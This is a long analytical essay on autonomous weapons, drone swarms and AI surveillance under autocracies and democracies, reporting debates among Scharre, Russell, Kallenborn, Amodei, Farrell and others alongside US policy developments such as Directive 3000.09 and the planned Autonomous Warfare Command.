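Autonomous weapons may eventually be able to tell civilians from fighters. Scharre thinks AI could become better than people at telling a rifle from a rake, though telling whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep is much harder. If software learned to do both, swarms would no longer meet Kallenborn's definition, but their owners could still order them to kill civilians. Russell's emphasis on deliberate selection avoids this problem. Kallenborn also warns that states planning genocide might want such swarms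 because signs of ethnicity are often visible.

Kallenborn doesn't say how many drones it takes. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute, he suggests that other countries might be justified in using force against a state that sent 10,000 drones to attack civilians, but probably not against one that sent two drones to attack a military base during a war. He thinks an exact threshold is probably impossible. In a later talk, START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, he compared autonomous swarms to chemical weapons, biological weapons that don't spread from person to person, and possibly small nuclear weapons.

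Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because they killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, spread over many attacks. A weapon can evidently count as a weapon of mass killing because of the total deaths it causes over a whole campaign.

### Scharre's objections to the film

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In December 2017 he published a critique of *Slaughterbots*, and its opening, reproduced by CNAS (2017), calls the film "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed. His quarrel was with four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes in full:

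- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones for use as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark wrote a joint reply. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long passages of it.

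The four authors pointed out that a factory was already mass-producing Switchblade drones, and predicted that autonomy would sharply increase the numbers. Production did rise sharply, but mostly without autonomy, because Russia and Ukraine found enough pilots. It is now hard to argue that states couldn't make enough drones. Scharre's doubt that they would make them to massacre people has held up better. Choussat thinks such weapons are close, but doesn't name a government that has built them for this purpose.

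The reply compared drone defence to the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had strong reasons to stop the bombers, yet after nine months its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. The comparison shows that defences can lag badly, but they can also catch up. By late summer 1944, Britain was stopping most of the V-1 flying bombs aimed at London.

Scharre was right that defences would appear. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 anti-drone systems on the market, and if three quarters of some types of drone fail to arrive in Ukraine, defences there are having a large effect. But the most important defence has been radio jamming, which cuts the link to a pilot or confuses satellite navigation. An autonomous drone that navigates by its own camera needs neither a pilot link nor satellite navigation. Defenders would have to rely more on nets, guns, microwave weapons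 and interceptor drones, and would need to have them in the right place beforehand.

Stopping drones is easier around an airbase than across a city. Wouters (2026) argues that modern armies need layers of defence that include cheap, mass-produced ways of stopping drones. Few cities far from a war have such defences, so the objection that drones can be stopped has become stronger for armies but weaker for civilians.

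According to the reply, mass-produced autonomous drones would, at a guess, cost less than AK-47 rifles, and the Islamic State group, with a budget of about $2 billion in 2015, could probably have bought millions on a black market. This assumes that somebody would sell that many. A group that bought one truckload at a time would give the police many chances to detect the purchases.

Scharre doubts that terrorists could organise a large attack. That doubt is weaker if software does the organising, but a group would still have to obtain, store, test and move thousands of weapons in secret, and software does little to help with that.

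In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, his last contribution to the exchange, Scharre (2018) predicted more drone attacks by non-state groups, on a larger scale and with more autonomy. He still thought they were unlikely to become large enough to count as mass destruction. He accepted that he and his critics agreed about much of the technology and differed mainly over its likely effects.

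By 2025 he had come closer to Russell on one point. He told 80,000 Hours that autonomy "totally breaks up" the ratio of one pilot to one drone and could let one person launch a swarm of 100. He said small tactical swarms might enter military use in 15 to 20 years, an estimate that already looks too long given Ukraine's experience. But biological weapons designed with AI's help scared him more than drones, because one could kill millions of people or even billions.

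### Terrorists, small states and large ones

Non-state groups already use drones often. During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a month. In January 2018, rebels in Syria sent 13 home-made drones against Russian bases. Russia said it had stopped them all, while the group that claimed the attack said it had destroyed an expensive missile launcher. Kallenborn found no independent evidence that a launcher had been destroyed, and both sides had reasons to lie.

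Ukraine carried out a more successful attack in June 2025, when it smuggled dozens of small drones close to Russian airbases and severely damaged dozens of aircraft. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point treats the attack as a warning about terrorism. It showed that small drones can do billions of dollars of damage deep inside a large and heavily armed country. However, the attack had the resources of a government at war, and it used dozens of drones, while Russell's argument requires thousands.

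The easiest way for a small group to get autonomous weapons in larger numbers may be through a friendly government. Russell cites a UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, perhaps without an operator choosing the targets. Libya was under a complete UN arms embargo at the time. Choussat suggests that states might supply such drones to terrorist proxies.

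Whether states would want drones for mass killing is less clear. Choussat thinks the United States and China would gain little, since they already have nuclear weapons, but that weaker states might build swarms as a deterrent. In his view, swarms could threaten a whole city more reliably than chemical weapons and, unlike a plague, wouldn't spread back to the attacker.

Kallenborn reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks swarms are a poor deterrent because a deterrent has to be reliable and an enemy has so many ways to stop them. That may depend on whom a state wants to deter, since a threat to use swarms might not be believable to a well-defended rival but could be to a neighbour with few defences. A government that wants to kill its own citizens isn't trying to deter anyone, and it controls the defences itself. Mass killing by such a government seems more plausible than the terrorist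 attacks in the film.

### Wars that start or grow by accident

Autonomous weapons could also contribute to mass deaths that nobody intended. Scharre compares the danger to stock market "flash crashes", which trading programs have sometimes caused by reacting to each other within milliseconds. Two autonomous forces might get into a "flash war" the same way. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too wildly, but Scharre sees no good equivalent in war, where no referee can stop both sides.

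Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with autonomous boats. One boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel, and a boat from the other navy classifies the movement as an attack and fires. Other boats from the first navy fire back. Within a minute several boats have sunk, and neither government knows whether the other intended to attack. If sailors had been aboard, their commanders could have told them to defend themselves but not to start a war. Scharre says people can act on such vague orders, but doubts that AI would do so as reliably.

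Scharre also tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Petrov distrusted the system, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and found that ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. A system programmed to respond to every warning would have responded to this one. Today's AI models might be able to reason as Petrov did, but Scharre argues that nobody could test how reliably they would do so, because there are no real nuclear attacks to test them on.

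Autonomous weapons may also make leaders more willing to fight. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to attack another country. Between well-matched rivals, this could lead to more small clashes, any of which might grow into a larger war. The argument doesn't depend on very advanced AI or on any malfunction.

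Swarms might make a crisis easier or harder to manage. Kallenborn notes that a state could send a few drones as a warning and add more only if it had to, which would give it finer control over escalation. Russell worries about this flexibility because a conflict that grows by small steps may never reach a point where leaders feel they have to stop.

The case for accidental war has two weaknesses. Scharre says that there are no real historical examples of one, although leaders have often miscalculated. Physical weapons are also much slower than trading programs. By his estimate, an exchange of missiles would take hours and a ground invasion days or weeks, which would usually leave governments some time to talk. The first clash between the boats could be over before any leader heard about it. People would still have to decide on the larger war, unless they had automated the retaliation too,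 but they would be under pressure from a public that had just seen its ships sunk.

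## The view that institutions matter more than the technology

People who doubt the warnings point out that governments spied on, blacklisted and jailed their critics long before they had AI, and that elected leaders took over courts and newspapers without it. They think a surveillance tool does about as much harm in a country as its courts, parties and elections allow. They also expect real governments to find AI less accurate and harder to use than the warnings assume. Scharre similarly doubted that governments would choose to mass-produce drones for massacres, even though they could build them.

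Truex interviewed Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, two political scientists who study Chinese censorship, for *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Pan pointed out that before large language models existed, China had cameras everywhere and was already preventing protests, partly by methods that needed no computers. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, add that the Communist Party's control still rests on a dense network of people, such as neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police. On democracies, Roberts said that elections, the rule of law and the separation of powers have "no substitutes in AI".

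During the pandemic, China used a colour code on each citizen's phone to decide who could travel. In 2022, depositors tried to travel to Henan province to protest after a corruption scandal at rural banks there. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. The officials could do this without advanced AI because they could change the codes and had little reason to fear the courts or the press.

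Surveillance on the Moscow metro identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour, finding that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates privacy. By then Russia no longer recognised the court. The precedent applies in the countries that still do, so the ruling protects people there but not in Russia, even though the technology is the same.

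Sania and colleagues found that the features that make AI systems useful for repression occur in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations. They had expected a sharp difference between the two. Several of these features, such as gaps in regulation and staff who ignore the rules on human oversight, are failures of institutions, which fits the sceptics' view. But some of the systems were in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, so living in a democracy is evidently not enough protection.

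Amodei's argument also contains a reply to the sceptics. A court can stop a president only if police officers and officials act on its judgment. If machines replaced those people, the court could lose its power without any change to the law. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest while governments still depend on human staff.

Iran illustrates both positions. Its government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but women kept defying it, and the cameras didn't prevent an uprising in January 2026, when millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* attributes the regime's survival to extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. But the government survived because it found enough people willing to shoot, and Amodei fears that a ruler with autonomous weapons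 wouldn't need such people.

### What people hide from their rulers

In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that AI would turn the dictator's habit of concentrating information into an advantage. The political scientist Henry Farrell and two colleagues replied in *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022). In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) summarises their argument that autocracies have great difficulty producing honest data, because officials falsify any figure that affects their careers. Software that learns from false figures will repeat the falsehoods. Its mistakes will also last longer than in a democracy, because fewer people are free to point them out.

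Citizens falsify information too. A ruler wants to stop people from criticising the government in public, so that they can't organise. The ruler also wants to know how angry they are, because a small protest can grow into a revolution if enough people have been hiding their anger. But people who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so suppressing criticism makes it harder to know how angry they are. Farrell says this is why autocracies run secret opinion polls and set up petition systems.

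Eddie Yang, now at Purdue University, tested whether AI gets around this problem. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, with a model that a Chinese company used to judge posts' political sensitivity. This let him approximate how censors train their software. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that censorship AI becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises. Training it on more posts from Chinese social media barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors didn't control, made it considerably more accurate.

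To illustrate the crisis result, suppose people in a town know that builders bribed inspectors to approve a school, but nobody dares to write about it. The training data for the censor's model therefore lacks the words they would use. Then the school collapses, thousands of people write about the bribes at once, and the model fails to classify the posts as dangerous just when the government most wants to delete them.

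There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The Twitter finding points to a partial solution for rulers, and Yang (2024) warns in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that they can collect such material from democracies. Farrell thinks this solution would be imperfect, because people outside China talk about different things. Large language models may be less affected than the software Yang studied, since many were trained on huge amounts of uncensored text.

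Censorship could weaken those models in another way. Chinese rules require models on the domestic market to avoid forbidden subjects. Pan told Truex that she once asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, for help with a trip to the Great Wall, and it deleted the conversation when Mao Zedong came up. A police analyst could hardly use a tool that did this. But many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a security ministry could probably retrain a model to discuss the forbidden subjects.

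An inaccurate censor can also be useful for profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, concluded that this was the main strength of an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company, even though its decisions differed notably from those of human censors.

The information problem is also worse for opinions than for movements. A woman can keep her view of the president to herself, but if she carries her phone, it will record that she spent an hour outside a courthouse. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* accepts that AI is good at recognising people whose pictures the police already have.

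Rulers may not need very good information either. A commenter on Farrell's post noted that the Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949 by relying mostly on informants and reports from local officials. A badly informed ruler isn't necessarily safer, though. Farrell and colleagues say in their essay's subtitle that AI "makes dictators more dangerous". A leader who believes a false report that the country is content could easily blunder into a crisis.

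### Two million suspects

Even if citizens hid nothing, a ruler would struggle to pick out opponents, because the people flagged by mistake would far outnumber them. Suppose 20,000 of a country's 200 million adults are organising against the government, and its AI system correctly flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. The system would flag 19,800 organisers and about 2 million other people.

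The system finds 19,800 organisers and misses 200. It also flags 1% of the other 199,980,000 adults, which is 1,999,800 people. Only about 1% of the roughly 2 million people it flags are organisers, despite the high detection rate. Harmless people outnumber organisers by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

In general, if a country has N adults and T real targets, and the system has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of flagged people who are real targets is dT / (dT + f(N − T)). Lowering the false-alarm rate makes an enormous difference:

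| False-alarm rate | Harmless people flagged | Organisers flagged | Organisers as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,999,800 | 19,800 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 199,980 | 19,800 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 19,998 | 19,800 | 50% |

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* uses similar figures to argue that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, and that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible. A perfect system may be impossible, but the table shows that a better one could still be far more useful to a ruler. A second system as accurate as the first could recheck the 2 million suspects. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, about half of the people still on the list would be organisers. In practice, both systems would probably use much of the same data and make many of the same mistakes.

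The argument about the choice between punishing harmless people and missing real opponents is stronger. If the police raise the score that counts as suspicious, the same model will flag fewer harmless people but also fewer organisers. The organisers will also change their behaviour once they work out what the system flags, so its accuracy last year is a poor predictor of its accuracy now.

Whether 2 million suspects is too many depends on what the police do with them. If an investigator spent a week on each, the job would occupy more than 40,000 investigators for a year. If the police only wanted to block 2 million people from buying train tickets before an election, a computer could do it overnight. The list also narrows the search for organisers, who make up one in 100 people on it, compared with one in 10,000 nationwide.

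### A ruler who doesn't mind mistakes

A ruler who wants people to be afraid may not mind false alarms. Pan has argued that Chinese officials accept many false positives to avoid any false negatives, even to the point of mass internment. An official may lose a promotion for letting a protest happen but is usually not punished for detaining a harmless shopkeeper.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* replies that false alarms teach citizens that obedience won't keep them safe, which should make them angrier and less obedient. In the example, though, obedience still helps a great deal, because a harmless person has a 1% chance of being on the list, compared with 99% for an organiser. Someone who knew these odds would have a strong reason not to become an organiser, even though nearly everyone on the list is innocent. Citizens won't know the odds, but they can notice that most of their quiet neighbours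 are left alone.

The number of people affected by the mistakes also matters. Pan thinks China's strict Covid lockdowns led to protests in 2022 because they disrupted daily life for much of the population. Pan isn't sure there will be a backlash if surveillance hurts only a small minority and everyone else mainly notices less street crime. In the example, 99% of harmless people never have any trouble. Roberts adds that more accurate systems might provoke less anger and so strengthen surveillance. Better AI would then help a ruler both find opponents and keep everyone else content.

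Fear of surveillance can still collapse quickly. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls it a "panopticon bluff" when people obey because they overestimate how much the state can see. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Visible failures can expose the bluff. After the lockdown protests, the Chinese government abruptly lifted many restrictions, but it also detained or pressured some protesters.

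### How long a government takes to use AI

Some of the warnings assume that governments will quickly put new AI capabilities to use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects on society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

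They think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They want societies to use a broad range of defences against AI's risks, and say the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harms that nobody prevented.

Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had earlier argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, swamped doctors with false alerts.

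A government that wanted a list of its likely critics would face similar delays. The tax office might identify people by one number and the health service by another. The police would need computers, training and someone to decide how to handle wrong entries. Local officials might stall, as those in China did when the Zero Trust system began catching them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

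Judging loyalty may also be particularly hard to automate. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. The police can check whether software read a number plate correctly, but they can't reliably check its assessment of a citizen who has never mentioned politics.

This argument is weaker when applied to repression, because much of the delay in medicine comes from caution. Hospitals move slowly because regulators, courts and patients hold them responsible for mistakes. A secret police force that answers to nobody can start using a faulty tool immediately. China's health codes were already in use by March 2020, when a Chinese news site reported that location errors were sending people into quarantine. An emergency and a government with few checks on it had removed most of the usual obstacles to adoption. Slow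 adoption may therefore offer the least protection under unaccountable governments, where people most need it.

### Predictions that would separate the sceptics from the alarmed

If institutions matter more than the technology, two countries that buy the same cameras and software should use them differently, and the difference should last as the software improves. If the warnings are right, the difference should shrink, because cheap and obedient AI would tempt every government and weaken the people who might resist.

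The sceptics also disagree with Amodei about where the danger is greatest. He ranks China first, followed by democracies with advanced AI. Carrozza and colleagues worry more about countries between democracy and autocracy, whose leaders want more control and could never have built China's system themselves, but can now buy much of it ready-made. Carrozza and colleagues conclude that AI helps countries already sliding towards autocracy more than it constrains them, and that a face-recognition network tied to a national identity database will be hard to remove even after a change of government. On this view, the technology does matter, but mainly where institutions are already failing.

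If institutions matter more than the technology, autocracies should also keep being surprised by their own people. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded more protests and other acts of dissent as digital control has deepened. They accept that surveillance may still be suppressing some dissent. A rising count can't show how many protests there would have been without the cameras. Research on Chinese police purchases is better evidence on that question.

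Another way to test this view is to look at the order of events. The sceptics would expect a leader to take control of the courts, the election authorities or the press first, and only then to use AI surveillance against the opposition, with little resistance. The strongest evidence against them would be a country with competitive elections where the surveillance came first, and where critics fell silent and the opposition weakened while the courts were still free to protect them.

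## The view that democracies need these tools to defend themselves

People who want democracies to have AI surveillance and autonomous weapons start with the threat of foreign attack. Strong courts and free elections may protect people from their own government, but they can't stop a foreign army. Some of these supporters also worry about misuse. Amodei, for example, would ban fully autonomous weapons at home but thinks there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign attackers, such as Russia in Ukraine.

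### When the radio link fails or time runs out

A piloted drone usually depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam by transmitting a stronger signal on the same frequency. Software can take over when the link is lost. In Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, according to Just Security, operators selected the targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its course and detonate even after losing contact with its pilot.

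How much autonomy an army needs depends on where the jamming starts. Suppose a drone flies 20 kilometres to the front and the enemy jams the last kilometre. The pilot can spot a tank from two kilometres away and mark it, and terminal guidance can then steer the drone to it. If the enemy jams the last 15 kilometres, the pilot never sees a tank to mark. The army must then aim at fixed coordinates, send a drone that chooses its own target, or find another kind of link. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, but the cable limits their range and can snag. Jamming is therefore a strong argument for terminal guidance, but it supports the use of autonomous weapons in fewer situations.

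Attacks can also come too fast for people to respond. A missile flying at 700 metres a second that appeared over the horizon 28 kilometres from a warship would hit it in 40 seconds. If ten arrived together and an officer had to approve each interception in turn, that would leave four seconds for each decision, and less after allowing for the interceptors' flight time.

Navies accepted decades ago that the need for speed justified automating the guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Speed is a weaker reason to let software choose which people to attack, because an attacker can often pick the moment, although some targets, such as a rocket launcher that fires and drives away, may be gone within minutes. A faster attack is also an advantage only if the target is the right one, and critics at a hearing in Washington in September fear that AI targeting could outpace the people who are supposed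 to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Autonomy could also help countries that are short of soldiers. Taiwan has about 23 million people and China about 1.4 billion, so Taiwan could never match the size of China's army. If one Taiwanese operator could launch a hundred drones, the difference in population would matter less.

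American officials often add that rivals will build these weapons whatever democracies do. The Congressional Research Service reports that some senior defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. It is plausible that rivals will build them, especially if Ukraine's description of the Russian V2U drone is accurate. But that doesn't mean democracies need the same weapons. A city threatened by autonomous drones needs nets and interceptors more than it needs drones that hunt people. The argument is stronger where autonomous weapons would let a rival defeat an army that relies on human pilots.

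### Arkin's argument that machines could be more humane

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made a moral case for autonomous weapons in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He argued that soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, exhausted or angry about the death of a friend. A robot has none of these feelings, and its designers don't have to make it protect itself.

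When a car approaches a checkpoint at night and doesn't slow down, a soldier who fears a bomb has perhaps three seconds to decide whether to fire, and may shoot a family whose driver didn't see the sign. A robot could wait until it was certain, because if the car did carry a bomb, the army would lose only a machine. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of the mission, and block any that broke them.

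Arkin attached several conditions. The machines would have to follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do in the same situation, though they would not have to be perfect. He has supported a moratorium until machines can outperform soldiers in this way. The machines would also do narrow jobs, such as dealing with snipers, and would work alongside soldiers instead of replacing them.

The main reply, from the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey and others, is that the laws of war require judgement that nobody knows how to program. Soldiers have to recognise when someone is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and commanders have to weigh the military value of an attack against the number of civilians it will probably kill. AI has advanced so much since 2009 that it is harder to argue that machines could never make such judgements. But it would still be difficult to show that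 a drone could make them reliably from a few seconds of blurred video while an enemy was trying to fool it.

Remote control could also provide much of the benefit Arkin hopes for, because the operator of a piloted robot at the checkpoint is in no danger either and could wait just as long. An autonomous robot would still have the advantage of not acting out of revenge, but a fault in its software could affect every checkpoint in the country, whereas a soldier's panic affects only one.

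The army that owns the robots could also change the ethical governor's rules, so Arkin's argument applies only to an army that wants to spare civilians but fails to because its soldiers are human. President Trump made a claim similar to Arkin's in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which says AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

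### Searching for terrorists, spies and criminals

The security case for AI surveillance begins with a shortage: intelligence agencies once had too few analysts for broad surveillance. This protected ordinary people, but it also meant an agency might miss a bomb plot because nobody was free to translate the messages.

In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government make telecoms companies help it monitor foreigners abroad. Its purposes include counterterrorism and cybersecurity, as Rostoum explains for CEPA. Suppose an agency uses it to monitor 400 phones linked to a terrorist group, each sending 100 messages a day. At ten seconds per message, reading all 40,000 would take 14 linguists a full working day. A language model could screen them all and flag the 400 most worrying for one linguist, who could check them in just over an hour.

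AI could help to find spies in a similar way. If one of the 5,000 people with access to a secret weapons programme were working for a foreign government, software could look for unusual downloads. It might wrongly flag 1% of the staff, but investigators could check all 50 of them. After a murder, police could compare a face from a security camera with photographs of known offenders, then test any match against phone records and alibis.

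Searching a whole population is much harder to justify, because a democracy looking for a hundred terrorists has the same problem with false alarms as a ruler looking for opponents. Even the most accurate system considered earlier would flag about 20,000 innocent people. A government might decide that preventing a massacre was worth 20,000 investigations, but it would also have created a list that a later government could misuse.

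The security case is therefore much stronger for watching people who have already given the authorities some reason to suspect them than for mass surveillance. Amodei makes a similar distinction. He wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services weaken autocracies from the inside, but considers domestic mass surveillance entirely illegitimate.

### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Lawfare noted in 2023 that many people, including some in the Defense Department, wrongly believed it banned certain kinds of weapons. In fact it has three main requirements:

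- The design of a weapon must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.
- The military must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development begins and again before troops receive them.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the last requirement, and so are supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, such as the warship's guns in the earlier example.

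The phrase "appropriate levels" is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. This flexibility is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But it also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that the military has broken the rule.

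*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, described the senior review as "incredibly rigorous". But Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that no weapon had needed the review by 2019, so there was little practical record to judge it by. The Pentagon can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

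Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, and it made no revision in 2025, so the 2023 rules are probably still in force. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

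Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require that people can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. The military would have to track failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Much of the testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds.

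### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. It would be the American military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that the army, navy and other services would each set up their own component.

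The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets October 1, 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says that if Congress doesn't pass a law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

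The command's name is a little misleading, because its stated mission is to build large numbers of affordable "unmanned capabilities", many of which could be drones with human pilots. In July, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous weapons for attack, although the Pentagon hadn't directly denied it. The command is evidence that the United States wants many more drones, but weaker evidence that it has decided to let them choose whom to kill.

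### Chips, allies and arms

Amodei's strategy for keeping democracies ahead begins with stopping sales of chips, chip-making tools and datacentres to the Chinese Communist Party. Leading AI models need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Most of these companies are in the United States and friendly countries such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. If those countries refuse to sell, China has to develop its own versions. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in producing leading chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would probably fall within those years.

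Some people argue that the United States gains influence when other countries depend on its technology. Amodei compares this argument to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

The value of the controls depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. If it takes two years, a three-year delay to China's chip industry could be decisive. If it takes ten, China may have caught up by then, and the controls will have given it a strong reason to do so. The controls would also do little to limit the surveillance China already carries out, since its cameras, informants and travel codes don't require the most advanced chips.

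The second part of the strategy, which Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also share intelligence and make sure they had enough drones and cyberdefences between them. To join, a country would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Countries that weren't natural allies could join later if they met these standards, so the benefits of membership would give them a reason to change.

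Amodei also wants the coalition to help democracies under attack, particularly Ukraine and Taiwan. His general rule is to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make democracies more like their autocratic opponents. This rule is easier to apply to surveillance than to weapons. A government that reads all its citizens' messages is plainly behaving like an autocracy. A drone that defends Taipei could also patrol a protest there, so whether it breaks the rule depends on how the government uses it.

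### The arms race, and governments that turn on their citizens

Critics think this strategy could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. They point to the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look threatening to another. Suppose a democracy builds 100,000 autonomous drones to deter an invasion. Its rival can't be sure they are only for defence, so it builds 200,000. The democracy takes this as proof that it was right to worry and orders more. Both countries are now spending heavily and are less safe.

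Amodei's own prediction that the leader in AI might gain a permanent advantage makes the dilemma worse. If he is right, neither side can risk coming second. Each has a reason to cut short its safety tests, and the side that is behind has a reason to attack before the other's lead becomes permanent. A coalition that denies China chips and tries to weaken autocracies from the inside could also reasonably look to China's leaders like a threat to their survival.

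The critics add that an autocratic government can be brutal to its own people without planning to invade anybody, and that treating it as an enemy could make it more dangerous. This is a fair warning against judging a threat only by a country's form of government, but it is less useful to Ukraine, which Russia has already invaded.

Supporters can answer that restraint by one side wouldn't end the race, because the other might pull ahead. That is probably true of a complete halt, but countries can choose what to build. Long-range swarms can protect a city but also threaten other countries' cities, whereas short-range interceptors only protect. A strategy that concentrated on defences would give rivals less reason to respond. An early lead might not last in any case. Hegseth's team calls its plan for the new command Project Agincourt, after the battle that English longbows helped to win in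 1415, but Vincent points out that France went on to win the Hundred Years' War.

The other objection is that the strategy trusts democratic governments with tools they could use against their own citizens. Amodei accepts this danger and compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which can turn on the body it protects. Besides the ban on domestic use, he suggests that courts or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or that developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight.

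American policy has so far emphasized speed more than safeguards of this kind. Trump's memorandum does prohibit using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech. But the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for AI, with no role for external regulators. A president who misused the weapons would head that chain. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

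Amodei's coalition would have a similar problem with its members. A country could join as a healthy democracy, receive chips and drones, and then elect a leader who took over the courts. The other members could stop further deliveries but couldn't easily take back what they had already supplied. They might also hesitate to expel a government whose army they needed.

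## Does AI surveillance reduce dissent?

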